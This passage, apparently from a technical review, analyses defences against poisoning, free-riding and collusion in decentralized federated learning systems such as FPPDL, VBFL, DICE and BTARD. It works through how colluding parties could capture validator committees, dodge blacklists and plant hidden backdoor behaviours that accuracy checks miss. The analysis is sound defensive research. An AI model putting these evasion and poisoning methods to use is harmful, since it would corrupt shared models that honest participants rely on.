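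Take five parties again, and suppose the three others on the list have a neutral score of 0.5 each. Party j's share is then f / (1.5 + f), where f is its own score. That share is below FDPDDL's threshold of 2/15 only if f is below 0.23. By the formula for the score, the buyer's accuracy would have to be about 38 per cent higher without j's contribution than with it, such as 90 per cent instead of 65. With FPPDL's threshold of 1/6, an accuracy about 25 per cent higher would be enough, such as 90 per cent instead of 72.

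Even this understates the damage needed for a report after one bad round, because FDPDDL averages each new score with the party's previous share. If all four parties on the list start at 0.25, a single bad round puts j below the threshold only if the buyer's accuracy is about 85 per cent higher without j's update, for example 90 per cent instead of 48. A seller that keeps doing damage eventually falls below the threshold, because its original share counts for less each round. If its updates lower the buyer's accuracy from 90 to 62 per cent in every round, the buyer reports it in the third.

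Most poisoning is much milder than that. Suppose party j's update makes the buyer's model read every 1 as a 7 but doesn't affect the other nine digits. About a tenth of the test images are 1s, so accuracy falls from 90 to about 81 per cent. Party j scores 0.40 and has a share of 0.21, well above the threshold. It could make the model misread two of the ten digits and still not be ejected. A hidden behaviour that appears only when an image contains a special mark would go undetected, because the buyer's validation images don't contain the mark.

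Xu and Lyu had the same difficulty with RFFL, their server-run design, when attackers trained on 1s labelled as 7s. The server removed free-riders within five rounds and caught attackers that scrambled their whole update, but it did not catch all the attackers that mislabelled one digit. Xu and Lyu suggest that a party which is right about the other nine digits may contribute enough to stay above the threshold, which in RFFL is one third of an equal share. They also say that such an attacker is hard to tell from an honest party with little or poor data.

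FDPDDL's second test is even less likely to catch free-riders. With five parties, a free-rider with a neutral score of 0.5 has a share of at least 0.143 (0.5 out of 3.5), even if the other three all score the maximum of 1. That is above 2/15 (about 0.133), so no honest buyer in a group of this size would report the free-rider on this test alone. In larger groups a report is possible in principle, but only if the others are implausibly useful. With 50 parties, removing any one of them would have to reduce accuracy by more than a quarter.

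The leniency makes an honest party that passes FDPDDL's labelling test fairly safe from ejection, unless other parties lie about it. A buyer with 600 images validates on only 120 of them, so its measurements can easily be off by a few percentage points, and an honest seller with unusual data may well lower the buyer's accuracy a little. Neither a small measurement error nor a small drop in accuracy will lead to a report.

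### Eight liars among twenty

A party can easily file a false report under this rule. Each party keeps its credibility list private, so the others cannot check whether a report follows from a low score. FPPDL requires a deposit from a buyer that complains about a missing delivery, but not from a party that reports another for low credibility.

Suppose 20 parties take part, eight of them work together, and a majority of the current members decides. The coalition wants to eject honest parties one at a time. It needs 11 reports for the first, so it has to find three honest parties that will report the victim too. Each ejection makes the group smaller and the next one easier:

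| Members | Reports needed | Reports needed from honest parties |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 3 |
| 19 | 10 | 2 |
| 18 | 10 | 2 |
| 17 | 9 | 1 |
| 16 | 9 | 1 |
| 15 | 8 | 0 |

After five ejections, the coalition holds eight of 15 seats and can eject the remaining seven honest parties without any help. To get there, it needs a total of nine reports from honest parties. The honest parties lose the power to eject coalition members even earlier. At the start, 11 of the 12 honest parties could vote out a coalition member, but after four ejections each side has eight parties and an ejection takes nine reports.

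Requiring reports from two thirds of the members would make it much harder for the coalition to take control. It would need six honest reports to eject its first victim, and 27 in total to eject the eight parties it must remove before it could act alone. But the 12 honest parties could never eject a coalition member, because that would take 14 reports.

The coalition can most easily get the honest reports it needs against a party with unusual data, which may already be below the threshold on several honest parties' lists. It may also be able to cause such reports by manipulating the labelling test, where the most common label counts as correct, because its eight members can agree on the same wrong label. On the house-number data, parties training alone reached only about 60 per cent accuracy with the simpler of FPPDL's two networks. At that accuracy, the right label would get about seven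 of the 12 honest votes on average, and eight coordinated votes would often beat it. Honest parties that gave the right label would then lose points, even on other honest parties' lists, and the weakest might fall below the threshold.

Votes to remove members raise similar problems outside machine learning. *EIP-225* (Szilágyi, 2017) proposed Clique, a protocol for running Ethereum test networks. Clique gives a fixed list of machines the right to add blocks, and more than half of them can vote to drop one from the list. Szilágyi noticed that dropping a machine can reduce the number of votes needed for the next removal, so that other pending proposals pass. To prevent this chain reaction, Clique lets a block change the status only of the machine it votes on. Any other proposal that now has a majority must wait until somebody votes again on the machine it concerns.

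This slows the shrinking of the group but doesn't prevent it. In one of Szilágyi's test cases there are four members, A, B, C and D, and a removal takes three votes. A, B and C vote to drop D. With three members left, a removal takes only two votes, so A and B drop C. Two votes would not have been enough before C helped remove D. FPPDL and FDPDDL lack even this safeguard, since the parties rescale their lists and check them again immediately after each ejection.

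Researchers working on wireless networks without a central authority were already looking for alternatives to such votes. In *Suicide for the Common Good*, Clulow and Moore call group decisions about removal slow, resource-intensive and "prone to manipulation". They propose that the accuser give up its own place in the network to remove another party. Eight liars could then remove at most eight honest parties, and would lose their own places by doing so. But an honest company would probably not leave a valuable collaboration to expel a free-rider.

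Moore, Clulow and colleagues, in *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks*, propose regular re-election, in which a node must keep winning the approval of its neighbours. If each of the 20 parties needed 11 approvals, including its own, a member of the coalition would need the approval of three honest parties in every election. It could no longer stay in just because honest parties had noticed nothing. But the coalition could eject an honest party if only two other honest parties also withheld approval, whereas under the reporting rule it needs three to join it. Re-election makes it easier to remove any party, including one that is merely unusual.

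RFFL offers some evidence of what happens when dishonest parties dominate the scoring, although in RFFL a server computes the scores and nobody votes. Xu and Lyu tested it with ten honest parties and 11 attackers that labelled 1s as 7s. The attackers' updates resembled one another and dominated the average, which made the honest parties look like outliers, so the server removed them. The honest parties' best model still reached 93.5 per cent accuracy and never mistook a 1 for a 7, but this was because they were now training alone, not because the defence had worked.

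In further tests, five honest parties faced two, five or ten such attackers, with the data divided in two ways. Almost all of these runs ended with only attackers left in the system, probably including at least one run that began with only two attackers among seven parties.

### Is it wrong to eject an honest party?

Lyu and colleagues do not regard every ejection of an honest party as a mistake. In the FDPDDL paper, they call a party with a low score "non-credible" and explain that this does not necessarily mean malicious. Such a party may follow all the rules but have little data, or data that are completely different from everyone else's. They think it reasonable to isolate it anyway, because the others are unlikely to gain much from its updates. (They don't always keep to this distinction, and in the discussion of free-riders the parties report a low scorer as "malicious".)

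This argument has some merit. In these designs each party wants a model that works on its own data, and a hospital that treats only adults may gain nothing from updates computed on children's scans. But it can avoid those updates without ejecting the children's hospital, because a low credibility score already means that it buys very little from that hospital. Ejection also stops the children's hospital from buying updates from anyone else. This is a sensible way to treat a free-rider, but the children's hospital did the work and may need the others' updates more than they need the ones it produces.

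The argument also fits badly with Lyu and colleagues' own reason for joint training, which is that one organisation's data may be too uniform to produce a model that works on other data. A party with different data can help fix that problem.

Lyu and colleagues rely mainly on the members' legal liability to guard against deliberate misconduct. A bank that signs its transactions under its own name has more to lose than an anonymous participant, which may well deter crude sabotage. But a victim needs evidence to sue. A buyer in FPPDL sees only the sum of its purchases, so it may notice that its model has got worse without knowing which seller is responsible. FDPDDL avoids this problem. A false report would be difficult to prove in either design, since only the accuser holds the labels behind its score. Both papers also allow for a permissionless ledger, on which the victim might not know whom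 to sue.

In the FDPDDL paper, Lyu and colleagues write that FDPDDL can always detect malicious parties colluding to lower an honest party's credibility or raise one another's, as long as most participants are honest. This claim is too strong, because the algorithm cannot distinguish false reports from true ones, and 12 of the 20 parties in the example above are honest. An honest majority guarantees only that the colluding parties cannot eject anyone on their own, and only until the total number of participants has shrunk.

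In the FPPDL paper, Lyu and colleagues concede that their design may not withstand parties that send arbitrary messages, omit messages or share everything they see with one another. They leave Byzantine parties and Sybil attacks to future work.

The paper sketches a possible remedy for parties that label honestly and then sell poisoned gradients. Each party would add up the gradients it has bought, test the result on data it has set aside, and signal if its model has become worse. If most parties did so, the whole system would stop. This would limit the damage from an attack that most buyers notice, but it would not identify the attacker. An attacker who only wanted to prevent the others from training a model together would still succeed.

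## Validator committees: VBFL and DICE

In FPPDL, every party tests every other, so the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of parties. Twenty parties run 380 tests in each round, and 100 parties would run 9,900. Later designs appoint a few parties as validators, who test everybody's updates and vote on them. With five validators and 12 parties in training, a round needs only 60 tests. But three colluding validators have a majority on a committee of five for that round, whereas a majority of all 20 parties takes 11.

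### A committee of top scorers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, described an early version. Committee members sit out the training for a round. Each of them measures the accuracy of every update on its own data, and the median of their figures becomes the update's score. The parties with the highest scores form the next committee. (A low score doesn't eject anybody. The founding parties decide whom to admit, and they turn away devices that the community has expelled for misconduct.)

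Li and colleagues argue that attackers can never join the committee if the first committee has an honest majority. A bad update needs the support of more than half the committee to be accepted, and each committee determines who sits on the next.

This assumes that attackers always send bad updates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can instead send good ones until it has a seat. They treat this case as a random draw from 1,000 active parties, and conclude that attackers have little chance of a majority unless they make up more than half of the parties. That holds only for large committees. Their attack tests had 90 active parties and 18 seats. If 36 of the 90 were attackers that sent good updates to win seats, a random draw would give them a majority about 11 per cent of the time.

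In those tests, the attackers sent random noise, and any that sat on the committee gave each other's updates high scores. The committee withstood a much larger share of attackers than plain averaging or the coordinate-wise median did. But attackers that send noise aren't trying to pass as honest participants, so the tests provide little evidence about the more dangerous strategy.

Electing the top scorers also means that honest parties with unusual data rarely join the committee, so updates are still tested mostly on typical data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may worsen the problem of uneven data. In their main test, which spread handwritten characters unevenly over 900 simulated devices, accuracy still stayed within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary federated learning.

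### VBFL: a new committee every round

Chen, Asif and colleagues (2021) presented VBFL in *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus*. VBFL randomly assigns each party the role of worker, validator or miner in every round. Their experiments used 20 parties: 12 workers, five validators and three miners.

The workers train the current model and send signed updates to the validators. Each validator votes for or against each update, and the miners collect the votes into blocks. All participants accept the block of the miner with the most stake, then average the updates that received at least as many votes for as against.

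Chen and colleagues first had each validator compare a worker's update with the previous shared model, and reject the update if accuracy fell too far. This failed because honest updates also caused a sharp fall. The shared model is an average of many parties' work, and a few passes over one party's data pull it away from that average. In the revised test, the validator makes one training pass over its own data and compares the result with the worker's:

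difference = accuracy of the validator's own model − accuracy of the worker's model

If the difference is greater than 0.08, the validator votes against the update. For example, if the validator's own model reaches 90 per cent, a worker's model passes with 85 per cent and fails with 80.

Chen and colleagues took the figure of 0.08 from a plot of 30 rounds in which they already knew who was malicious. They say that real validators would not know this, and suggest that each party could learn a threshold from its own past as a worker. The test also assumes that workers and validators hold similar data. This was true in the experiments, where each party had a random share of the MNIST digits and every validator measured accuracy on the same full test set. With uneven data, honest workers could fail the test, as honest parties can fail FPPDL's labelling test.

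Stake in VBFL is a record of past rewards, and nobody has to put up a deposit. A worker whose update passes earns one unit for each training example in each pass over its data, which in the experiments came to 3,000 × 5 = 15,000 units per round. A validator earns one unit for each signature it checks and one for each vote, or at most 24 units with 12 workers. Tying stake to training avoids a problem that Rangwala and colleagues see in ordinary proof of stake, which may let participants with a lot of money and poor data dominate. But a validator earns the same amount whichever way it votes, and loses nothing if it lies. The worker also calculates its own reward, so it has a reason to exaggerate how much data it used.

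A worker with more votes against it than for it earns nothing and receives a flag. After six consecutive flagged rounds, the others blacklist it and refuse all further communication. (A party is a worker in only 60 per cent of rounds, so the count presumably skips the rounds it spends in other roles.) Like the need for several reports in FPPDL, the six-round threshold protects honest parties against bad luck but doesn't help those with unusual data. An attacker can also avoid the blacklist, and keep getting turns on the committee, by sending a good update after every five bad ones.

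### VBFL's results

Three of the 20 parties were malicious and added random noise to their updates whenever they were workers. VBFL still reached 87 per cent accuracy after 100 rounds, while ordinary federated learning fell to about 12 per cent, barely better than guessing one of ten digits.

VBFL's accuracy still ended up roughly ten percentage points below that of a run without attackers. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the model never properly learning the attackers' data, which made up 15 per cent of the total. That seems unlikely to explain all of it, because single parties in the FPPDL tests reached about 94 per cent with only 600 images each. The threshold caught most but not all of the noisy updates, and the rest may well have contributed to the gap. Chen and colleagues don't report how many honest updates the validators rejected, though this was measured for a later system,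 PoCQ.

In another test, the three attackers also reversed their votes whenever they were validators. Accuracy hardly changed, and Chen and colleagues conclude that a few malicious validators cannot disrupt the process. But the attackers could outvote the other two validators only if all three were on the committee, which happens in 0.9 per cent of random draws. In those rounds, no attacker would have been left to send a bad update for them to approve.

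When miners were chosen by stake, none of these attackers produced the winning block in three runs, whereas they won six and ten rounds out of 100 when miners competed on computing speed. This is partly because they sent noise from the start and so earned very little stake. An attacker that trained honestly for 50 rounds would have about as much stake as anyone else.

### The chance of a captured committee

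Suppose 20 parties include four attackers who behave well enough as workers to avoid the blacklist. Of the 15,504 possible five-member validator committees, 480 include three attackers and 16 include all four. The attackers therefore have a majority with probability 496/15,504, or 3.2 per cent. Over 50 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.968^50, or about 80 per cent.

A larger committee reduces the risk:

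| Validators drawn from 20 | Captured in one round, 4 attackers | At least once in 50 rounds, 4 attackers | Captured in one round, 8 attackers | At least once in 50 rounds, 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2% | 80% | 30% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 30% | 25% | over 99.9% |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 93% |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight attackers are likely to hold a majority on even a committee of 15 at some point during training, though they would be well short of one if everyone voted. These figures also assume that honest validators never make mistakes. If one of them wrongly approves a bad update, two attackers on a committee of five can get it accepted.

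In VBFL, attackers who control the validator committee for one round can replace the model. Suppose three of the four attackers are validators and the fourth is a worker. The three reject the 11 honest updates and approve only the fourth attacker's, which becomes the new global model. A new committee is drawn for the next round, so the attackers probably lose control straight away, and honest training can repair crude damage. A hidden behaviour might survive much longer, because later validators test only overall accuracy. The 11 honest workers each lose their reward and get a flag, but a party with no earlier flags cannot be blacklisted after one round.

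Capture can last much longer under Li and colleagues' rule, because each committee's scores decide who sits on the next one. With eight attackers and five seats, a captured committee can give the top scores to the attackers who are training that round. Those attackers then form the next committee and do the same for their accomplices. The argument that an honest first committee keeps attackers out forever also implies that a captured committee can keep them in.

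### DICE: validators with a deposit

*DICE* (Lin, Xie et al., 2026) presents a system for adapting large pretrained models in a network that anyone may join. A requester, such as a medical institution, pays for the work. Workers train on their private data, and validators check and combine the updates.

Each validator must lock up a deposit of between one and one and a half times a fixed minimum, so each extra identity requires another deposit. Lin and colleagues assume that honest validators hold more than two thirds of the total stake. Given the limits on deposits, attackers with less than a third of the stake must then make up less than half of the validators.

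Their threat model includes workers and validators that send false results, copy other people's work or stop responding, alone or together. It assumes that the blockchain and file storage are reliable and that the requester is honest, since the requester wants a good model and so has no reason to cheat.

In VBFL, two honest validators may disagree because they test on different data. DICE gives all validators the requester's validation data and the same procedure, so they should get exactly the same result. An update must reach a minimum score, which the requester adjusts as the model improves. But the validators cannot correct a bad choice of data. If the requester's data contain no children's scans, every honest validator may reject the children's hospital's update, and the consensus will uphold the rejection.

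DICE splits the checking into small tasks. With 100 workers, there are 199 tasks, made up of 100 updates to test and 99 steps that each merge two results. If the model is too large for some validators, the requester divides it into slices, which adds more tasks. Lin and colleagues recommend that each validator do at least seven tasks (log₂ 100, rounded up), so nobody has to test all 100 updates.

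### Fingerprints before results

A lazy validator could wait for somebody else's result and submit it as its own. To prevent this, DICE has validators commit to their results before they reveal them in full. For each task, a validator first publishes two hashes:

fingerprint = H(result)

commitment = H(result followed by the validator's address)

H is a hash function, and its output doesn't reveal the result. The copier can repeat the fingerprint, but it can't compute a commitment with its own address without having the result. Once the validators agree on a fingerprint, they reveal their results, and the smart contract checks each one against the earlier commitment. Parts of the result that other tasks depend on, such as the weight of an update in the average, have to be public earlier. The rest, including the model's outputs on the validation data, stays hidden until the end.

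This stops strangers from copying an honest validator's result, but colluding validators can still compute a result once, share it privately and each hash it with a different address.

For most tasks, the first fingerprint stands unless another validator submits a different one. A dispute cancels the result and any later results that depend on it, and the contract then draws a committee to vote. The last task in each tree of merges, which produces the combined update, always goes to a committee. Before a round ends, the contract also assigns tasks at random to validators who have already done their share, so that each undisputed task is very probably checked by at least one honest validator.

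DICE's committees are much larger than VBFL's. Seats are drawn in proportion to stake, and in the main experiments a committee had about 891 votes on average. With 1,173 equal deposits, those votes would belong to roughly 620 different validators. Attackers needed 421 votes to win. They could expect about 178 with 20 per cent of the stake and about 297 with a third, so capture was practically impossible in either case. With around half of the stake, they would win about half the time.

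If too few parties respond, the task could wait forever. The contract therefore sets a time limit for each stage, based on how long earlier stages took. When the limit passes, any active participant can call the contract to stop the task. The requester can then restart it or keep the model as it stands and take back the remaining money.

### DICE's tests and costs

Lin and colleagues tested DICE on three image tasks and six biomedical text tasks, with uneven data and 20 per cent of both workers and validators malicious. The final models reached between 96 and 99 per cent of the performance achieved with honest parties and unlimited hardware. The attackers collected no rewards, but when the passing score stayed fixed during training, they collected between 9 and 11 per cent of the workers' rewards. This suggests that VBFL's fixed threshold may also be a weakness, although the two tests are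 different. Lin and colleagues do not report how often validators rejected honest workers.

In these tests, attackers copied results or sent false ones, but they never stayed silent. A round of the image tasks needed at least 1,036 of the 1,173 validators to do their share of the tasks, so it would have timed out if 138 of them, or 12 per cent, had refused to take part. The attackers had about 235 validators, enough to stop every round. They would have given up their rewards, but a competitor who wanted the project to fail might not mind.

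DICE also needs many validators. Its theoretical analysis uses a target failure probability below one in a trillion for each task, but the experiments used one in a hundred to save money. With otherwise identical settings, the stricter target would require about 7,000 validators to check 100 workers.

Lin and colleagues ran the system on a private test network and discuss transaction fees without measuring them. *iDML* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives fees for another system, in which devices that meet train each other's models for payment and validators vote on whether the training helped. One vote cost $1.73 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the Polygon network at January 2023 prices. If each of DICE's 1,173 validators made seven commitments and one reveal per round at those prices, a round would cost about $16,000 on Ethereum and $42 on Polygon. Validators could reduce this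 by sending several commitments in one transaction.

### When a deposit deters

Slashing is the confiscation of a deposit for misconduct. It deters a validator that cares only about money if

g < p × S

where g is the gain from cheating, p is the chance of detection and S is the part of the deposit that the cheat would lose. If cheating brings in 50 tokens and the others catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 100 tokens.

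An honest validator faces a similar calculation. Suppose the committee wrongly overrules it with probability e, and each vote earns it r tokens after costs. It will take part only if

e × S < r

If honest validators make a profit of two tokens per vote and err 1 per cent of the time, the penalty must stay below 200 tokens or they will leave, so anything between 100 and 200 works. At an error rate of 5 per cent, it must stay below 40, which is too low to deter cheating. A penalty that is too high may even help attackers, since the committee is easier to capture once honest validators leave.

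Yu and colleagues set the penalty for a bad contribution at about what the cheater hoped to earn, and write that this makes the expected gain from cheating zero or less. Their formulas guarantee this only if the validators catch at least half of all bad contributions. If nobody votes before the deadline, the contract treats the contribution as good and pays in full.

Their rules also give validators a financial reason to vote for rejection. Suppose a device pays ten tokens for training, seven for the party that helps it and three for the three validators. If all three validators approve, they earn one token each. If all three reject, they share the ten tokens that the contract takes from the helper's deposit, or about 3.3 each. A validator that disagrees with the majority loses tokens even when it is right, so the safest vote is the one it expects from the others.

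In Yu and colleagues' simulation, ten attackers with mislabelled images kept losing tokens until their deposits fell below the minimum and they were ejected. Accuracy then began to recover. In effect, the deposit limits how many votes a party can lose before it is ejected, whether or not it deserved to lose them.

DICE has a penalty for any validator whose result differs from the agreed one:

penalty = base penalty + (disputed share of tasks) × (validators' reward for the round)

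The disputed share includes tasks that a dispute affects indirectly. Validators earn more when they complete more tasks, so some may cheat by starting disputes to gain time. Lin and colleagues therefore designed the formula so that the penalty exceeds any extra reward this could bring.

Lin and colleagues switched the penalties off in all but one experiment, which compared results with and without them. Without penalties, honest validators had to do about 90 per cent of all tasks because attackers kept starting disputes. With penalties, the share fell to between 6 and 11 per cent, the same as without attackers. But the attackers were programmed to start disputes only when they would gain from it, so a penalty larger than the gain was bound to stop them. It would not necessarily stop a competitor who profits from a bad model, because that gain comes from outside the system and the formula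 doesn't cover it.

In DICE's experiments, a single wrongful penalty would cost an honest validator more than the average validator would earn from the whole task. All 1,173 validators shared a reward of one ether (Ethereum's currency) per round, so the average validator would earn about 0.085 ether over 100 rounds. The base penalty alone was 0.1 ether. A penalized validator would also be removed, because every validator had deposited exactly the minimum of 8.91 ether and DICE drops anyone who falls below it.

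An honest validator could incur this penalty because different graphics processors can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, and even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash. DICE requires uniform rules for computing and recording results, but it also suggests recording numbers to 18 decimal places so that cheats can't guess them, which leaves little room for these differences. A captured committee would be worse, because it could make a false result official, and the contract would then confiscate tokens from the validators who reported the true one.

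### Letting everyone vote

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) avoids the risk of a captured committee by having all parties vote on every update. Each update needs more than 50 per cent approval. The parties first use public data to train "judge" models that recognise unusual training behaviour, then elect one judge by secret ballot. Each party runs every update through the elected judge and votes according to the result. With 100 parties, this takes 10,000 checks per round.

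The tests used pictures of cats and dogs, and the attackers labelled some of their dog photographs as cats. The shared model stayed above 98 per cent accuracy with up to 35 per cent of the parties malicious. With 25 per cent malicious, the judge caught between 95 and 100 per cent of the bad updates in most rounds after the first few.

The judge probably rejected many good updates too. Carney and colleagues report an F1 score, which penalises both missed attackers and false alarms, of about 70 to 75 per cent for most of training. Together with the detection rate, this implies that around four in ten rejected updates came from honest parties, and that the judge rejected between a fifth and just over a quarter of all honest updates. The majority vote cannot correct these errors, because all honest parties use the same judge and so make the same mistakes. The parties had similar pictures, so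 losing some of their updates did little harm to the model.

Carney and colleagues suggest that smaller groups of voters could make the process more efficient. That would bring back the risk of capture.

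## BTARD: accusations settled by recomputation

In FPPDL, VBFL and DICE, a vote settles disputes about a party's conduct, so enough liars can convict anyone. BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce) replaces the vote with a calculation that everybody can repeat. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes BTARD, which is meant for volunteers and small research groups who pool their computers to train a large model on public data. BTARD uses neither a blockchain nor a central server.

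### One step of training

Every party holds a copy of the model and in each step computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter. A public random seed determines which training examples the party uses, so anyone else can repeat the calculation.

Suppose there are 16 parties. Each one cuts its gradient into 16 parts and publishes a hash of every part. It then sends part 1 to party 1, part 2 to party 2 and so on, and the recipients check the parts against the hashes. Party 1 combines the 16 versions of part 1, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone, and the other parties do the same with their parts. Each party sends about as much data as two full gradients, however many parties there are, whereas a central server's load would grow with the number of parties.

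The parties combine the parts by a clipped average, a method from *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020). For a single parameter, the clipped average is the value x for which

the sum over all parties of (g_i − x) × min(1, τ / |g_i − x|) = 0

where g_i is party i's value and τ limits how hard any party can pull. A value within τ of x counts in full, and a value further away counts as if it were exactly τ away. Suppose nine honest parties send +0.1, seven attackers send −10, and τ is 0.1. The plain average is −4.3, but the clipped average is about +0.02. At that point the nine honest parties pull upwards by 0.078 each and the seven attackers pull downwards by 0.1 each, which comes to 0.7 in both directions. The attackers would gain nothing by sending −1,000 instead.

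They have still moved the result from 0.1 to 0.02, and they could do this in every step. A party that combines a part could also ignore the formula and send out any result, because nobody else has all 16 versions.

The parties can catch a false combination because the clipped differences must add up to zero, even after everyone multiplies them by the same random numbers. Once the hashes of the results are public, the parties jointly draw these numbers, and each party publishes one product for each part. Everyone can then check that the 16 products for a part add up to zero. Accomplices could publish false products to balance the sum, but anyone who recomputed their gradients would find out.

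For the joint draw, each party picks a secret random string and publishes a hash of it. Once all the hashes are out, the parties reveal their strings and combine them into one random number. The hashes prevent anyone from changing a string after seeing the others. A party that dislikes the outcome can refuse to reveal its string, but the others then ban it and repeat the draw.

The same draw picks the validators and the party that each of them must check. A validator skips its own work for the next step and recomputes the other party's last gradient instead. Attackers can't choose to cheat only in steps when nobody will check them, because the draw happens after they have committed to their gradients.

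With seven attackers among 16 parties and one validator per step, an honest validator checks any given attacker in 3.75 per cent of steps (1/16 × 9/15). An attacker cheats about 27 times on average before a validator catches it. Spacing out the attacks doesn't improve its odds, whereas an attacker in VBFL can avoid the blacklist by sending a good update now and then. If all seven cheat in every step, the last of them is caught after 37 steps on average.

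### ACCUSE: the loser of the dispute leaves

A validator that finds a mismatch broadcasts an accusation, and every party then recomputes the disputed gradient. If its hash differs from the one the accused published, they ban the accused. Otherwise, they ban the accuser. Gorbunov and colleagues cite the Code of Hammurabi, whose first law prescribes death for a man who brings a capital charge and can't prove it.

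The number of accusers makes no difference under this rule. If FPPDL's majority rule applied to these 16 parties, the seven attackers would need only two mistaken reports from honest parties to eject an honest party. Under ACCUSE, seven false accusations would remove the seven attackers and nobody else. The attackers also can't slow down training for long by making accusations, since each one removes one of them.

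Recomputation also catches attacks that the accuracy tests in FDPDDL and VBFL would miss, because a validator doesn't need to know what an attack looks like. If a party alters its gradient to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, the hash won't match the validator's, as it wouldn't for random noise or a free-rider's invented numbers. However, if somebody has poisoned the public data, honest parties will train on it and their gradients will pass every check.

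A malicious validator can approve an accomplice without checking anything, and nobody will notice. Attackers can't arrange to be paired this way, because validators are assigned by draw, but such pairings slow detection. The figures of 27 and 37 steps already include this delay.

A more awkward problem is that different graphics processors can produce different hashes for the same work, which could also make an honest validator in DICE lose its deposit. In BTARD this could split the group, because every party recomputes the disputed gradient on its own machine. Parties with one type of processor might ban the accused while those with another ban the accuser.

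Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) describe a remedy in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They trained at a higher precision than needed, rounded the intermediate results, and recorded how they rounded the doubtful cases. With this method, three types of NVIDIA processor produced identical results for an image model and a small language model. BTARD has no such step. Gorbunov and colleagues ran their language-model tests with 16 parties on identical processors, so the problem would probably not have shown up there.

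### ELIMINATE: faults that nobody can prove

Some misconduct leaves no evidence. Party A may send its data to everyone except party B, and B can't prove that nothing arrived. For such cases BTARD has ELIMINATE, which lets B remove A without proof, but B must leave too. Clulow and Moore had already proposed the same rule for wireless networks.

Attackers can use ELIMINATE against honest parties, but they lose one of their own each time. Starting with nine honest and seven malicious parties, the numbers develop as follows:

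| False uses | Honest parties left | Malicious parties left | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 44% |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 43% |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

If b of n parties are malicious, one false use of the rule changes their share from b/n to (b − 1)/(n − 2). This lowers their share if they are in the minority and raises it if they are in the majority. For example, nine attackers facing seven honest parties could remove all seven and still have two members left.

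In the table, honest machines are still the majority, but only two of the original 16 machines are left, so the project may not survive. Although the model has not been corrupted, a competitor who wanted to stop the training has more or less succeeded.

Honest parties can do similar damage by accident. BTARD treats missing a deadline for sending data as a violation, so a volunteer whose home Internet connection drops may look like an attacker. A partner who then follows the protocol removes both the volunteer and itself. Gorbunov and colleagues don't estimate how often this would happen.

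An attacker might also try to get two honest parties removed along with itself by sending two ELIMINATE messages at once. To prevent this, the parties collect all accusations and eliminations during a step and process them at the end of the step in a fixed order, with accusations first. Once a party is removed, the others ignore any remaining messages that involve it, so each attacker can remove at most one honest party.

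### How newcomers earn trust

The protocol described so far starts with a fixed list of parties and can remove parties but not add them. Gorbunov and colleagues add a procedure for admitting strangers that is meant to keep a Sybil attacker from outnumbering the honest parties.

A newcomer starts on probation. It computes gradients like everyone else and signs and publishes their hashes, but the others leave its gradients out of the average, and it can't combine parts or serve as a validator. From time to time, a randomly chosen validator recomputes one of its gradients. After T approved checks, the newcomer becomes a full member. A single missing or false hash gets it banned, whether during probation or afterwards.

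Holding many identities therefore takes a lot of computation, because each one has to do a full share of the work. Suppose an attacker with one machine divides its time equally between two identities, and T is 10. Each identity has the right answer ready for only half the checks and passes all ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the attacker does far better to spend all the machine's time on one identity.

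The number of newcomers on probation may not exceed half the number of full members. With 16 full members, eight newcomers can be on probation and any others have to queue. Without this limit, an attacker could send in a thousand newcomers and spread the validators' checks too thinly to catch anyone.

Probation can take a long time. Gorbunov and colleagues estimate that a newcomer needs

T × n / (k × (1 − δ))

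steps to collect T checks by honest validators, where n is the number of parties, k is the number of validators per step and δ is the malicious share. With 16 parties, one validator and seven attackers, each check takes about 28 steps. If T were 50, probation would last about 1,400 steps, or 11 hours at the speed of the language-model tests described below. None of this work improves the model, which seems a poor deal for somebody who wants to donate an evening of computing time.

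Gorbunov and colleagues acknowledge gaps in this protection. A malicious validator that approves accomplices without checking them saves computing time, which it can use for another identity. The attackers' share of the total computing power must therefore stay slightly below half. A banned attacker can also return under a new name after another probation. Gorbunov and colleagues recommend setting T high enough for the model to recover from one attack before the same attacker can start the next. They call the procedure a heuristic and offer no proof for it, and their experiments used fixed groups that nobody could join.

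### What the 2022 experiments found

The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and an image network that reaches 93.5 per cent accuracy under normal conditions. Seven of the 16 parties behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the others banned them.

In some crude attacks, the attackers reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 1,000, or all sent huge values in the same random direction. In other tests, they trained on false labels, sent gradients 1,000 steps out of date, or sent the honest parties' average multiplied by a small negative number. The subtlest attack was "A Little Is Enough", in which the attackers agree on values within the normal spread of honest gradients.

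The honest parties usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. With a low τ and one validator per step, the model recovered from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two validators. Using two of the 16 parties as validators takes an eighth of the computing power. When only three of the 16 parties were malicious, or when the seven attacked in only one of every ten steps, one validator was enough in all cases.

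Without an attack, the low τ reduced the final accuracy by 0.6 per cent, and a higher τ made almost no difference. The clipped average and two kinds of median, run on a trusted server without validators, failed against most of the attacks. This comparison shows how much the bans contribute, but it favours BTARD, which had to withstand the attackers only until it banned them, while in the other runs they could continue to the end.

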